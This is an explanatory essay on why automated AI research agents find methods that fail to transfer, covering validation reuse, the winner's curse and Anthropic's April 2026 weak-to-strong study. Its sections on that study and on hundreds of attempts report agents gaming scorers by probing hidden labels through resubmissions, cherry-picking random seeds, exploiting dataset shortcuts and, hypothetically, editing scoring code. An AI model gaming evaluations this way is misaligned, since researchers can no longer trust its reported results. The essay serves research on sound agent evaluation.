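# Why automated research agents find methods tied to one model or dataset, and whether testing on several domains helps

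## What an automated research agent does and how its work is scored

An automated research agent is an AI system that proposes methods, runs experiments on them and decides from the results what to try next. In machine learning, the method is usually a way of training a model. The agent, a large language model with access to a computer, writes the code, starts the run and reads the score, and no person steps in between attempts. Such agents have improved training scripts that skilled people had already tuned by hand, but it is less clear whether their discoveries work elsewhere. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes agents that looked for ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's answers. Anthropic wrote that its agents "capitalize on opportunities unique to the models and datasets they're given", so their methods might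 fail elsewhere. It suggested letting agents test on several domains and datasets while they search. But a method can fail elsewhere for several unrelated reasons, and testing on more domains addresses only some of them.

### One turn of the loop

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a loop called *autoresearch* (2026) that is small enough to follow in full. It gives an agent one graphics processor and three files. The agent does not change prepare.py, which downloads the text and contains the code that computes the score. It may change any part of train.py, which contains a small language model and the code to train it, and is about 630 lines long according to Garry's List. A person writes the third file, program.md, in ordinary English. techntrek (2026) compares it to a job description that sets out what to optimise, what is off limits and what to do when a run fails.

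In each turn, the agent picks a change and edits the training script, train.py, to make it. Early in Karpathy's own run, for example, it halved the batch, the amount of text the model processes between two adjustments of its parameters, from about 524,000 tokens (word fragments) to 262,000. The agent then runs the script, which trains a new model for exactly five minutes, and the scoring code measures how well that model predicts text it did not train on. If the result beats the best so far, the next turn starts from the edited script; otherwise the agent discards the edit. Repeatedly changing a method and keeping the changes that improve its score is called hill-climbing.

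The score is validation bits per byte:

$$\text{bpb} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here $p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$ is the probability the model gave to token $t_i$ given the tokens before it, and $B$ is the length of the text in bytes. Lower scores are better. A model that gave equal probability to each of the 256 possible bytes would score 8. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens keeps scores comparable when an edit changes the model's vocabulary.

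Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered part of AutoML, the older practice of automating the choice of a model's design and settings. Fortune (2026) explained that AutoML systems mostly use random variation or evolutionary algorithms to decide what to try, whereas an agent can read papers and form hypotheses. An agent can also read its own past results, which seems to help a lot. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop on a task with the same kind of score. Agents found 16 improvements in 200 trials when they could see the shared record of earlier attempts, and 3 in a run without it. Each setup was run only once, but the difference is large. Using the record also makes every new attempt depend on earlier scores, which affects how far those scores can be trusted.

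### What the scores are computed on

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. A model learns its parameters from the training set. Scores on a validation set guide the search or the choice among methods. A held-out test set is data used for neither training nor validation. The single score in Karpathy's loop comes from a validation set.

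*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) gives a formal version of the problem this creates. Suppose all the data come from one source, a probability distribution $\mathcal{P}$. The true risk $R(h)$ of a model $h$ is its average error over everything that source could produce, and the validation risk $\hat R_{D_{\text{val}}}(h)$ is its average error on the examples in the validation set. For a model that someone picked without looking at the validation set, the second number is an honest estimate of the first: too high as often as too low, roughly. After many rounds of edit and feedback the agent reports its best model $\hat h$, and the quantity to worry about is

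$$R(\hat h) - \hat R_{D_{\text{val}}}(\hat h).$$

This gap can be large even if no model has trained on those examples, because the agent picked $\hat h$ for doing well on them.

The same thing happens to a test set that people use repeatedly. *Dataset splitting*, a University of Cambridge teaching page, advises using test data only once, ideally. It gives the example of a researcher whose method scores 64% on 100 test items against a rival's 68%, a difference of four items. If the researcher keeps changing settings and retesting until the method passes 68%, the whole gain may come from a few answers that changed by chance. The researcher has then used the test items to choose the method, which makes them a validation set.

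In one experiment from *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent had to find a way to estimate an AI model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on only 32 of them. Each candidate method used results from five models to predict the score of a sixth, rotating through all six, and the agent saw only the prediction error. Over 34 candidate methods, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. The improvement did not carry over to a seventh model that the experimenters had held out, where the error went from 3.90 to 4.00, although a single model is a weak test.

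Reuse does not always do this much damage. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined over a hundred competitions on Kaggle, where entrants repeatedly check their progress against the same data, and found little overfitting from it. However, those competitions typically score entries on far more than six cases. Agents on competition tasks do seem to lose some performance when they choose their final entry by its validation score. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments on MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 Kaggle-style challenges, in which choosing by test score instead raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that difference is probably luck, since choosing by test score favours entries that happen to do well on the test data.

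Whether data is held-out depends on how people and agents use it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner hid one benchmark from their agents entirely, but used it themselves to pick which of the leading methods to study further. They point out that it was a validation set for that choice, and they used a separate audit with simulated conversations as their test. In *Weight Coding* (2026), where agents edit a recommender system, the search uses some days of user data to find edits and other "filter" days only to discard edits whose effect changes sign. Strictly speaking, the filter days are also validation data, but the search probably overfits to them more slowly because it gets so little information from them. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the experimenters fixed the data split before any run, let the agents optimise on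 151 items, and scored the final solutions themselves on the other 107.

So far, the new examples have come from a familiar source. An out-of-distribution split is test data chosen to differ from the training data, though often the same people build both parts in the same way. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of Anthropic's April study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe a task where they trained on the easier problems of a programming collection and tested on its harder ones, so the difficulty changed while the source stayed the same. A domain is a kind of task or data with its own source, such as chat preferences, mathematics or code.

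Transfer means that a method keeps its gain on a model, dataset or scale other than the one it was found on. A transfer test normally uses the method to train a new model, since the method is what has to transfer. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticize existing benchmarks for research agents for testing a method on the same dataset the agent used to develop it. In their system, an agent might use the image collections ImageNet and CIFAR-10 to design a loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The test then uses that loss function to train a classifier on a third collection, CIFAR-100, which was hidden from the agent. Algorithms often did worse on the hidden datasets than on the ones used to develop them.

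### Luck, quirks and cheating

A gain may fail to carry over because the score was lucky. Suppose Karpathy's script scores 0.980 and an edit brings it to 0.978, but ten runs of the unedited script with different random seeds (the number that fixes a model's random starting parameters) score anywhere from 0.977 to 0.983. The unedited script can then reach 0.978 by chance. Running both versions again with several new seeds would expose this. The validation text is also a finite sample, so it will favour some edits by accident. Testing on fresh text from the same source can reveal this, but repeated runs on the same text cannot.

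This worry is realistic. Garry's List wrote that each of the 15 changes kept in Karpathy's chart of 83 experiments had helped, but a commenter in the Hacker News thread started by simonpure noted that the last one was labeled "random seed 42 -> 137". *The era of (auto) research* (Bakouch, 2026) describes a rule to prevent such records, under which an agent's result counts only once it passes a statistical threshold. Agents sometimes seek lucky scores deliberately. In the study by Chen and colleagues, an AI monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had re-run the same model in the hope of a higher score. A few more runs will show that a score obtained this way was lucky.

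Exploiting a quirk, by contrast, produces a real gain. A quirk is a regularity that exists in one setup but not in others, where a setup is the models, datasets, scorer and compute budget within which the agent searches. Suppose all the training and validation text comes from websites that end every page with the same long legal notice, and the agent adds a component that is good at reproducing long passages word for word. The score improves with every new seed and on fresh pages from the same websites, but the component does nothing on novels or computer code. Only text from another source would reveal this limitation. An out-of-distribution split would miss it if the split consisted of longer pages from the same sites.

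Quirks can come from the training setup as well as the dataset. Halving the batch size helped in Karpathy's run because it fit more model updates into five minutes, but it may not help someone who trains for a week. Karpathy openly says that the loop finds the best model for one machine within one time budget. Checking whether the change helps beyond that setup requires a longer run or a larger model, rather than new text. Anthropic describes such quirks as "opportunities unique to the models and datasets", and testing on several domains is a sensible way to address the ones that come from data.

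An agent cheats when it gets the score without doing the task. In a hypothetical example, the agent changes train.py to train on the validation text, and bits per byte drop to 0.2, which no five-minute run could reach without cheating. Testing on text that the agent's code could not read would expose this. But if the agent instead changed the scoring code to report half the true value, scores on new text, or even on ten new domains, would also be falsely low as long as the same code computed them. Catching that requires a scorer that the agent cannot alter, or a person who reads the code. Ning and colleagues had an external evaluator measure every trial so that a script could not simply print a better number.

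A faulty scorer can produce the same result without any bad intent. The evaluator in *Weight Coding* ranked the correct item by counting how many other items had strictly higher scores. Tied items didn't count, so an edit that gives many items the same score moves the correct one up the list. The researchers tested an edit that collapsed the system's internal representations of its items, which should ruin a recommender. The share of correct items in the top ten instead rose from 0.626 to 0.639. The researchers then added a stricter measure that places tied items ahead of the correct one.

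### Hundreds of attempts

People can fool themselves in these ways too, but a person tries only a few methods. Karpathy's loop does about 12 runs an hour, or 100 in a night. When he ran it on a larger project he had already tuned by hand, the agent tried roughly 700 changes in two days, and about 20 of them lowered the validation loss, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). The search is even faster with more agents. Ning and colleagues measured about 2 trials an hour with one agent and 18 with ten. Their main runs totaled 1,197 trials, of which the loop kept 45.

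Running more experiments makes all three problems worse. The best of several hundred noisy scores usually overstates how good its method is. An edit that helps only in the setting being tested can raise the score by the same small amount as one that would help everywhere, so a long search picks up many narrow edits along with the general ones. The agent also has more chances to find a flaw in the scorer. Anthropic suggests that the volume of experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying, and that evaluation could then become the hard part of research.

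Meanwhile, fewer people look at any single run. Writing for the technical publisher O'Reilly, a user of Karpathy's loop reported that over 40 experiments the agent kept nine changes, discarded 28 and crashed three times. The user went through the logs only when progress stalled, and found that a linter, a program that tidies code, had been interfering. Whenever the agent saved its script with a certain training setting at 0.5, the linter lowered that setting to 0.3. As a result, the agent had been drawing conclusions from scripts that differed from the ones it wrote.

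## The weak-to-strong experiment of April 2026

Anthropic's remark about agents and their particular models and datasets came from one study, in which agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a capable model when the only labels come from a less capable one. On the score that guided their work, the agents did far better than the researchers who built the experiment. Their best idea also worked well on mathematics but less well on code, and a trial on one of Anthropic's commercial models produced no measurable gain.

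### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Nobody can test this directly yet, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They first fine-tuned the small model, that is, trained it further, on correctly labeled examples of one task. This weak teacher then labeled new examples, making some mistakes, and they fine-tuned a much larger model, the strong student, on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do with good supervision.

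A student can outdo a weaker teacher because it has already learned much from the text it trained on. A model that can write complicated code probably also has the information to tell whether a piece of code follows an instruction. The teacher's labels mainly have to bring that knowledge out, a process researchers call elicitation. But the student may also learn to reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

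The performance gap recovered, or PGR, measures how far the student gets. In the notation of *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), it is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

where "weak" is the teacher's performance, "weak-to-strong" is the student's, and "strong ceiling" is that of the copy trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher picks the better of two chat replies 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 75%. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.75. A student at 58%, worse than its teacher, would score −0.1. Because the formula divides by the gap, PGR becomes jumpy when the gap is small. With these figures, a difference of eight answers in a thousand separates a PGR of 0.93 from one of 0.97. If the gap were only five points, the same eight answers would move PGR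 by 0.16.

Before any agent worked on this problem, Burns and colleagues tested methods devised by people, and none worked consistently in all settings. They used models from the GPT-4 family, and with a teacher at the level of GPT-2, plain training typically recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks. On OpenAI's preference data for ChatGPT, it recovered roughly 10%. They then added a training term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradict the teacher. For the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, but for smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training.

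### Nine agents and one scorer

In the April study, Wen and colleagues used two open-weight models from the Qwen family. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. A "base" model has learned to predict text but hasn't been trained as an assistant. The pair suited the experiment because the gap between the models was large, the teacher still did better than guessing, and a fine-tuning run took less than two hours.

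They built three testbeds, each a series of two-way decisions:

| Testbed | What the model decides | Training and in-distribution test data | Out-of-distribution test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | Which of two replies is better | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Mathematics | Whether a solution is correct | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests |
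| Code | Whether a program is correct | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

The agents that produced the headline results searched for methods on chat preference alone. Wen and colleagues reserved mathematics and code for testing the finished ideas, because agents kept finding ways to solve these tasks without using the teacher or the student's abilities. The team had tried to prevent such shortcuts in advance. In the code data, for instance, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that a model could not guess the label from how hard the problem looked.

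Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, each in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with code for training models and working versions of the earlier methods. They posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code to a common store. Nobody prescribed a workflow, but each agent received a different and deliberately vague starting direction. One direction, which Clark (2026) quotes from the study in *Import AI 454*, was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, in which a model labels data from its own knowledge. A second team of nine without such directions settled on similar ideas and ended at almost three times the human score, well below the directed team's score.

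Wen and colleagues removed all training and test labels from the sandboxes. To score a method, an agent sent its predictions to a remote server, which returned the performance gap recovered (PGR). There was no limit on submissions. The researchers considered a cap but found that only a very tight one, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of search, would suppress abuse. Under looser caps, the agents budgeted their submissions.

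Each score gives an agent some information about the hidden labels. An agent can change its prediction for one example, resubmit the rest unchanged, and infer the correct label from whether PGR rises or falls. Some agents did this for the five examples they were least certain about. According to Anthropic, the researchers detected and disqualified such entries, but an agent that only compares legitimate methods also learns from the scores. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that "essentially our test set is a validation set".

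An older result suggests how much this access can help. Burns and colleagues found that stopping a student's training when its accuracy on the true test labels peaked raised PGR by about 0.05 on the ChatGPT preference data and by 0.15 on the language tasks. They did not count this as a valid method, because someone with only weak labels could not know when to stop. An agent with unlimited submissions can find that point, and can make many other choices the same way. Burns and colleagues had also checked their own methods against the true labels many times, but they kept GPT-4 and about half the language tasks out of that process. Reserving mathematics and code served the same purpose in the April study.

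### From 0.23 to 0.97

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. One trained the student on all the teacher's labels, and another only on the labels the teacher was confident about. A third used the answers the student gave before any fine-tuning as labels. The fourth trained the student to write critiques that would help the teacher judge. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preference.

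The agents reached 0.97 after five days and about 800 agent-hours. Wen and colleagues put the cost at roughly $18,000 in computing and model fees, or about $22 per agent-hour.

The humans' 0.23 and the agents' 0.97 are not a fair comparison. Two people working ordinary days put in perhaps 110 hours in a week, and these two were tuning known methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and started with the earlier methods already running. Anthropic also says it picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, with a single objective measure of success. The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best of many scores on the data that guided the search, but the gap is so wide that this selection is unlikely to explain all of it.

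One of the agents' simple methods trains the student for two passes on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then for three passes on all the examples at half the learning rate. It scored 0.68, three times the human result, although it closely resembles one of the four methods the researchers had tuned. The most successful method that Wen and colleagues describe in detail scored 0.93 and is much more complex. Without using labels, it searches the strong model's internal activations for a direction that separates better replies from worse ones, then trains mostly on examples where that direction and the teacher agree. Next, it makes small random changes to the model's parameters, favoring those that make its predictions both confident and consistent when the two replies swap places. The final prediction combines sixteen models trained this way.

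### The EM posterior method

A third method, which scored 0.78, is the one that the technical report names in its account of the trial on a commercial model. "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a procedure that alternates between estimating hidden quantities, here the true labels, and refitting the model that depends on them.

Statisticians have long used EM to clean up labels from unreliable people. When several people label the same examples, their disagreements show who makes more mistakes, and EM estimates the error rates and the true labels together. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, pointed out that this fails with one label per example because, with nothing to compare the label to, EM estimates that every labeler is perfect. They used a trained model's predictions as the missing second label. The weak teacher in the April study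 also gives one label per example, and the agent's method gets the second from the strong model.

Before any fine-tuning, the code shows the strong model two replies, A and B, and reads off the probability of each letter as the model's answer. The difference $\log p(A) - \log p(B)$ is the margin. A large positive margin means the model strongly favors A, and a margin near zero means it has almost no preference. The code repeats this with several wordings of the question and with the replies in both orders, so three wordings would give six margins per pair.

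For every pair, the code then computes four features: the teacher's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether the strong model and the teacher favor the same reply. These feed a model of the teacher's errors,

$$\text{TPR}(x) = \sigma(a \cdot x + a_0), \qquad \text{FPR}(x) = \sigma(b \cdot x + b_0)$$

where $x$ stands for the features and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. TPR is the chance that the teacher answers "A" when A really is better, and FPR is the chance that it answers "A" when B is better. The code has no correct labels to fit these with, so it chooses the coefficients under which the teacher's actual answers are most probable.

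Bayes' rule then combines the two opinions:

$$P(y \mid w, x) \propto P(w \mid y, x)\,P(y \mid \text{margins})$$

Here $y$ is the true label and $w$ is the teacher's label. The first factor on the right comes from the error model, and the second is the prior, which comes from the strong model's margins. The result is the posterior, a corrected label expressed as a probability.

As an invented example, suppose the average margin for a pair is 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% chance that A is better, but the teacher has answered "B". On pairs like this, the teacher answers "B" 35% of the time when A is better and 60% of the time when B is better. The weight for A is 0.70 × 0.35 = 0.245 and the weight for B is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, so the posterior probability of A is about 58%, and the strong model narrowly overturns the teacher's label. If the margin were 0.08, a 52% chance for A, the weights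 would be 0.182 and 0.288, the posterior probability of A would be about 39%, and the teacher's label would stand. With this teacher, the margin has to exceed $\ln(0.60/0.35) \approx 0.54$ for the method to change a "B" label to "A".

The code next adjusts the posteriors so that the confident ones stay sharp and the doubtful ones move closer to even. It then fine-tunes the student on them, refits the error model using the student's predictions, and recomputes the posteriors. After two such rounds, the student answers new questions without the error model.

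For this to work, the strong model has to favor the better reply more often than not, without any fine-tuning and when answering with a single letter. Its margins have to be wide enough to outweigh the teacher on pairs that the teacher gets wrong, and they should be narrow or unstable on pairs where the strong model is unreliable. The two models also need to make different mistakes. If both tend to favor the longer reply, their agreement will look like confirmation. If the margins are close to zero everywhere, the prior is close to even for every pair, and the method mostly returns the teacher's labels with altered confidence.

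Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, prompted pretrained Llama 3 models without examples to judge truthfulness, mathematical solutions and chat replies. Even with a highly optimized prompt, accuracy was often no better than guessing. Qwen3-4B-Base must have done better than guessing on the April study's chat data, because the EM posterior method could hardly have scored 0.78 otherwise.

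### From chat to mathematics and code

Wen and colleagues tested whether the ideas worked on other data by applying two that the agents had found on chat preference to the mathematics and code testbeds. They allowed themselves to retune settings but not to add or remove any part of a method. The agents' best idea, which had produced the headline score, reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second idea reached 0.75 on mathematics and made performance on code worse.

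The result on mathematics is the study's strongest evidence that the search found a real improvement, because a lucky score on the chat data would be unlikely to recur on contest problems. However, Wen and colleagues do not specify which data guided the retuning. If they chose the settings by the test scores on mathematics and code, the figures are a little too high, though choosing a few settings gives far fewer chances for a lucky score than hundreds of hours of search. On code, the method's score of 0.47 is half its score elsewhere, but Anthropic notes that it is still double the human baseline.

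According to Wen and colleagues, the second idea failed on code because it relies heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions (its answers without examples or fine-tuning), which are much weaker on code than on mathematics. In a sense, then, the idea does generalize to any task where the student's zero-shot answers are decent. An agent that works only on chat preference can't discover this condition, because it always holds there.

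Both tests kept the same teacher and student models, so they show how the ideas performed on new data but not with a new model.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers then tried an idea on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's training infrastructure and a dataset of preferences about helpful chat replies. The best configuration improved the held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which was too small to distinguish from noise.

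Anthropic's two accounts differ on which idea this was. In its news post, Anthropic wrote that the researchers tried the agents' "most effective method". In the technical report, Wen and colleagues call it one of the top-performing ideas and identify it as the EM posterior method, which scored 0.78, well below the best score of 0.97 and also below the 0.93 of the sixteen-model method. Clark repeated the news post's version in his newsletter, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* attributed the 0.5-point figure to the "best method".

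The technical report is the better guide to which method was tried on Sonnet 4, because it names the method, points to its description, and explains the failure in a way that fits no other method in the report. If it is right, nobody has reported a Sonnet 4 trial of the idea that scored 0.97 on chat and 0.94 on mathematics, and it is wrong to say that the winning method's gains vanished in production. The method that failed there was a less successful one, the EM posterior method, which may also have failed earlier, in the transfer tests. The second idea in those tests likewise relied on the student's untrained predictions, and it broke down where they were poor. However, Wen and colleagues do not name that idea, and Anthropic calls it the second-best, which does not fit the EM posterior method's score of 0.78.

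Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the base model's margins between the two replies, which were too weak on the production data to correct many labels. They suspect that they elicited the model's judgment badly. They used only its single-letter choice between A and B. They did not let it reason before answering, and they did not compare the probabilities it gave to longer continuations.

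Earlier work by Wen, Ankner and colleagues independently shows that the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4 contains usable knowledge about which replies people prefer, and that a better procedure can get it out. They also started from this model and wanted preference labels without human help. Their algorithm searched for a whole set of labels in which the model could predict each label well from all the others, instead of reading off one letter per pair. They labeled 5,000 pairs this way, trained a reward model (a model that scores replies) on them, and used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

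That is not conclusive for the April trial, which may have used different data. The same paper includes a test designed to make the algorithm fail, in which the "better" poem was whichever one mentioned the sun. The algorithm did no better than guessing, because the pretrained model did not associate mentioning the sun with being a good poem. If the raters for the production dataset applied rules that a base model is unlikely to associate with helpfulness, richer prompting might not have helped much either.

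This trial shows that a method with a high PGR on small models can have no detectable effect on a large one, so transfer is not automatic. A single trial cannot show how often transfer fails. Even if nine in ten of the agents' leading ideas would work on Sonnet 4, one picked at random would still fail one time in ten. Weak margins gave the method little to work with, but the trial changed the model, its size, the dataset and the training system all at once, so it cannot show whether the new model or the new data made them weak. The gain of 0.5 points was within the noise, which is compatible with a small real effect. It cannot be compared directly with the PGR of 0.78, because the report neither converts it to a PGR nor states how large the gap was.

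Anthropic claims that its agents tend to exploit features of one setup. The Sonnet 4 result alone would be weak evidence for this. The agents' idea that hurt performance on code adds some support, and the shortcuts agents found in the mathematics and code data add considerably more. The claim seems fair as a description of a tendency, but the study can't be used to estimate how often agents do this, and the best idea's score on mathematics is a clear exception.

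Anthropic's later results are more encouraging, but they don't repeat the test. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that methods found on small models kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. The step from a four-billion-parameter model to Sonnet 4 was probably much larger. In August, Anthropic described agents that searched directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours they closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score on its safety benchmarks, compared with 72% for the released model. These agents ran their experiments on the model they were trying to improve, so their methods didn't have to transfer to another model.

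### What the researchers recommended

Wen and colleagues also recommend that, after searching on several domains, researchers test the resulting ideas on entirely new datasets. They had already tried an out-of-distribution split, the more usual safeguard, but it was not enough, because on mathematics and code, ideas that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on the out-of-distribution problems.

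Testing on several domains during the search is meant to change which ideas the agents keep, while testing on new datasets afterwards only measures the ideas they kept. If the April agents had received scores on code as well as chat, they would have seen within hours that one idea made code worse, and could have repaired or dropped it.

The same dataset can't be used to follow both pieces of advice. The April study followed only the second, using mathematics and code as the new datasets. If the researchers had included those two in the search, they would have needed a fourth domain for a fair test. Searching on more datasets might not have predicted the result on Sonnet 4 either, since every score would still have come from the same small student. Wen and colleagues treat model size as a separate problem, and expect ideas from small models to fail on large ones and the reverse.

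## False gains from choosing the best of many scores

The best of many scores is usually inflated by luck, even if the agent broke no rule and exploited nothing peculiar to its data. Retesting on new examples from the same source reveals this, so a second domain isn't needed. The problem is severe with a few dozen test questions and fairly mild with several thousand.

### The best of 150 equally good methods

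Suppose an agent tries $N$ methods that are all equally good, and each measured score is the true score plus a random error. If the errors $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_N$ follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, any one score is right on average. The highest score is not. Its expected error, known as selection bias or the winner's curse, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k \varepsilon_k\right] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

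To prove the bound, we first note that for any $\lambda>0$, $e^{\lambda\max_k\varepsilon_k}$ is at most the sum of all the $e^{\lambda\varepsilon_k}$, and each term has mean $e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$. Because the exponential function curves upward, this implies $\mathbb{E}[\max_k\varepsilon_k]\le \frac{\ln N}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}$. Setting $\lambda=\sqrt{2\ln N}/\sigma$ minimizes the right-hand side and gives the bound.

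The August study by Chen and colleagues reported the best of roughly 150 scored methods on benchmarks with about 200 test examples each. If all 150 methods have a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error of a score on 200 questions is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/200}$, or about 3.5 percentage points, and the bound is 11 points. This is a little high, because the largest of 150 independent errors averages about 2.65 standard deviations, or 9 points. The winner would therefore score about 59% on average, despite its true accuracy of 50%. The bound is much too high when there are few candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) puts the best of four at 1.03 standard deviations, compared with a bound of 1.67.

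The bias grows slowly with the number of methods. Ten times as many methods would raise it from about 9 points to 12, while four times as many questions would halve it.

A real agent should still expect less than nine points of inflation, because all 150 methods are tested on the same questions, and an easy set raises every score without favoring any method. Suppose every method gets the same 75 of the 200 questions right and the same 75 wrong, and chance decides the other 50. The spread of the scores is then 1.8 points, and the winner's expected inflation is under 5 points, half the figure for independent errors. In Hu and Tang's experiments, where language models rewrote their own instructions, the competing rewrites shared 40 to 56% of the error variance in their measured gains. That much shared error would reduce the inflation by roughly a quarter to a third.

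Real methods also differ in quality, which helps too. If their true scores have a standard deviation of $s$ and the unshared errors a standard deviation of $e$, the winner's score is too high by

$$\kappa_N\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

on average, where $\kappa_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. With $s$ and $e$ both at 3.5 points, the 150-method example gives about 6.6 points, and half of the winner's lead over the average method is real. Methods of equal quality are therefore the worst case. It is not a far-fetched one, though. When Hu and Tang used only 16 test questions, between 1% and 51% of the best rewrite's lead over its batch was real, depending on the task and model.

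### When each score shapes the next attempt

These figures assume that the agent wrote all its methods before seeing any score. In a research loop, each score influences what the agent tries next. This adaptive reuse of the validation set can produce much larger false gains than choosing the best of a fixed set of methods.

An agent that knows nothing about 200 yes-or-no questions could submit 150 lists of random guesses and see only the score of each list. Picking the best list would give it a score of about 59%. It could do better by reversing every list that scored below 50% and then taking the majority vote of all 150 lists on each question. After the reversals, the lists would average about 52.8%, and the vote would be right on about 75% of the questions because it combines the small amount of information in each score. On new questions, the vote would be right half the time. An agent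 that isn't trying to exploit the scores could also move toward this kind of false gain by averaging the models that scored well.

Wen and colleagues saw something similar in April 2026, when they set no limit on submissions. In an extreme case, an agent trained a method with many random seeds, kept the model from the luckiest seed, trained the next generation of models on that model's outputs, and repeated the process. The new models probably inherited some of the lucky model's lucky answers, and each round of picking could add more. The researchers had not predicted this.

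By August, the rules counted seed-picking as cheating, but re-runs of the same model still made up 26 of the 39 cheating attempts that Chen and colleagues confirmed. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" and concluded that it made sense to keep playing. The agent was right that re-running could raise its score, because the best of ten re-runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the model's typical result. Averaging the ten runs instead reduces the noise by about two-thirds, so re-running is good practice if the agent reports the average. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a re-run of a method that already worked. None became a method that the researchers reported. Deliberate re-runs are probably a smaller problem than the ordinary competition among all the methods, which inflates the top score even when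 no one is trying to inflate it.

Hu and Tang measured this effect in a simple loop. In each round, a Qwen model received its current instructions and four of its failures, then wrote four new versions of the instructions. The loop kept the best version if it beat the current one on a fixed set of selection questions. They also measured accuracy on 600 held-out questions that the loop never used. In a preregistered study, the final version's score on the selection questions exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. After the first rewrite, most proposals made the instructions worse, so a loop with 16 questions had many chances to accept a bad change that happened to score well.

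The inflation has a limit, perhaps because a lucky winner is hard to beat. A new version has to exceed a score that is already too high, which takes a larger real improvement unless the new version benefits from the same luck. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It fits their finding that, with 16 questions, versions that replaced an earlier winner overstated their gains by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 expected on fresh questions. Lock-in could also make a loop reject real improvements, but they found no clear sign of that. In the one setting where they drew new questions every round, the final instructions were no better. Stricter rules for accepting changes, including significance tests, did not reliably beat keeping the highest-scoring version. Using more selection questions led to better instructions for sorting questions by type, but not for mathematics.

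The problem is worse when agents score their own work. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran agents on Kaggle-style competitions. When the agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores, their results on the real test peaked early and then declined as the search continued. Earlier researchers had attributed such declines to overfitting. The *AIRA2* team then used one fixed, hidden search set for every candidate, had separate code compute the scores, and kept a third set for the final choice. The decline disappeared, and after 72 hours the agents ranked 18.4 percentile points higher than without these changes. Choosing the final entry on the search set worked almost as well as choosing it on the third set, which suggests that reusing the search set had done little harm. The team blames lucky splits and faulty scoring for the earlier decline, but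 it changed both at once, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

Other results with fixed, hidden test data are also fairly reassuring. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six research agent designs on 18 machine-learning tasks, three times each, with 100 attempts per run. The agents saw only validation scores, and the researchers' software tested the code with the best validation score once at the end. On a scale where 1 is the full range of the task's measure, the designs averaged test gains of 0.13 to 0.19. Their validation and test gains differed by 0.025 to 0.045 on average. Sometimes the test gain was larger than the validation gain, so the average inflation was smaller than these differences.

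### Why searches on large validation sets hold up

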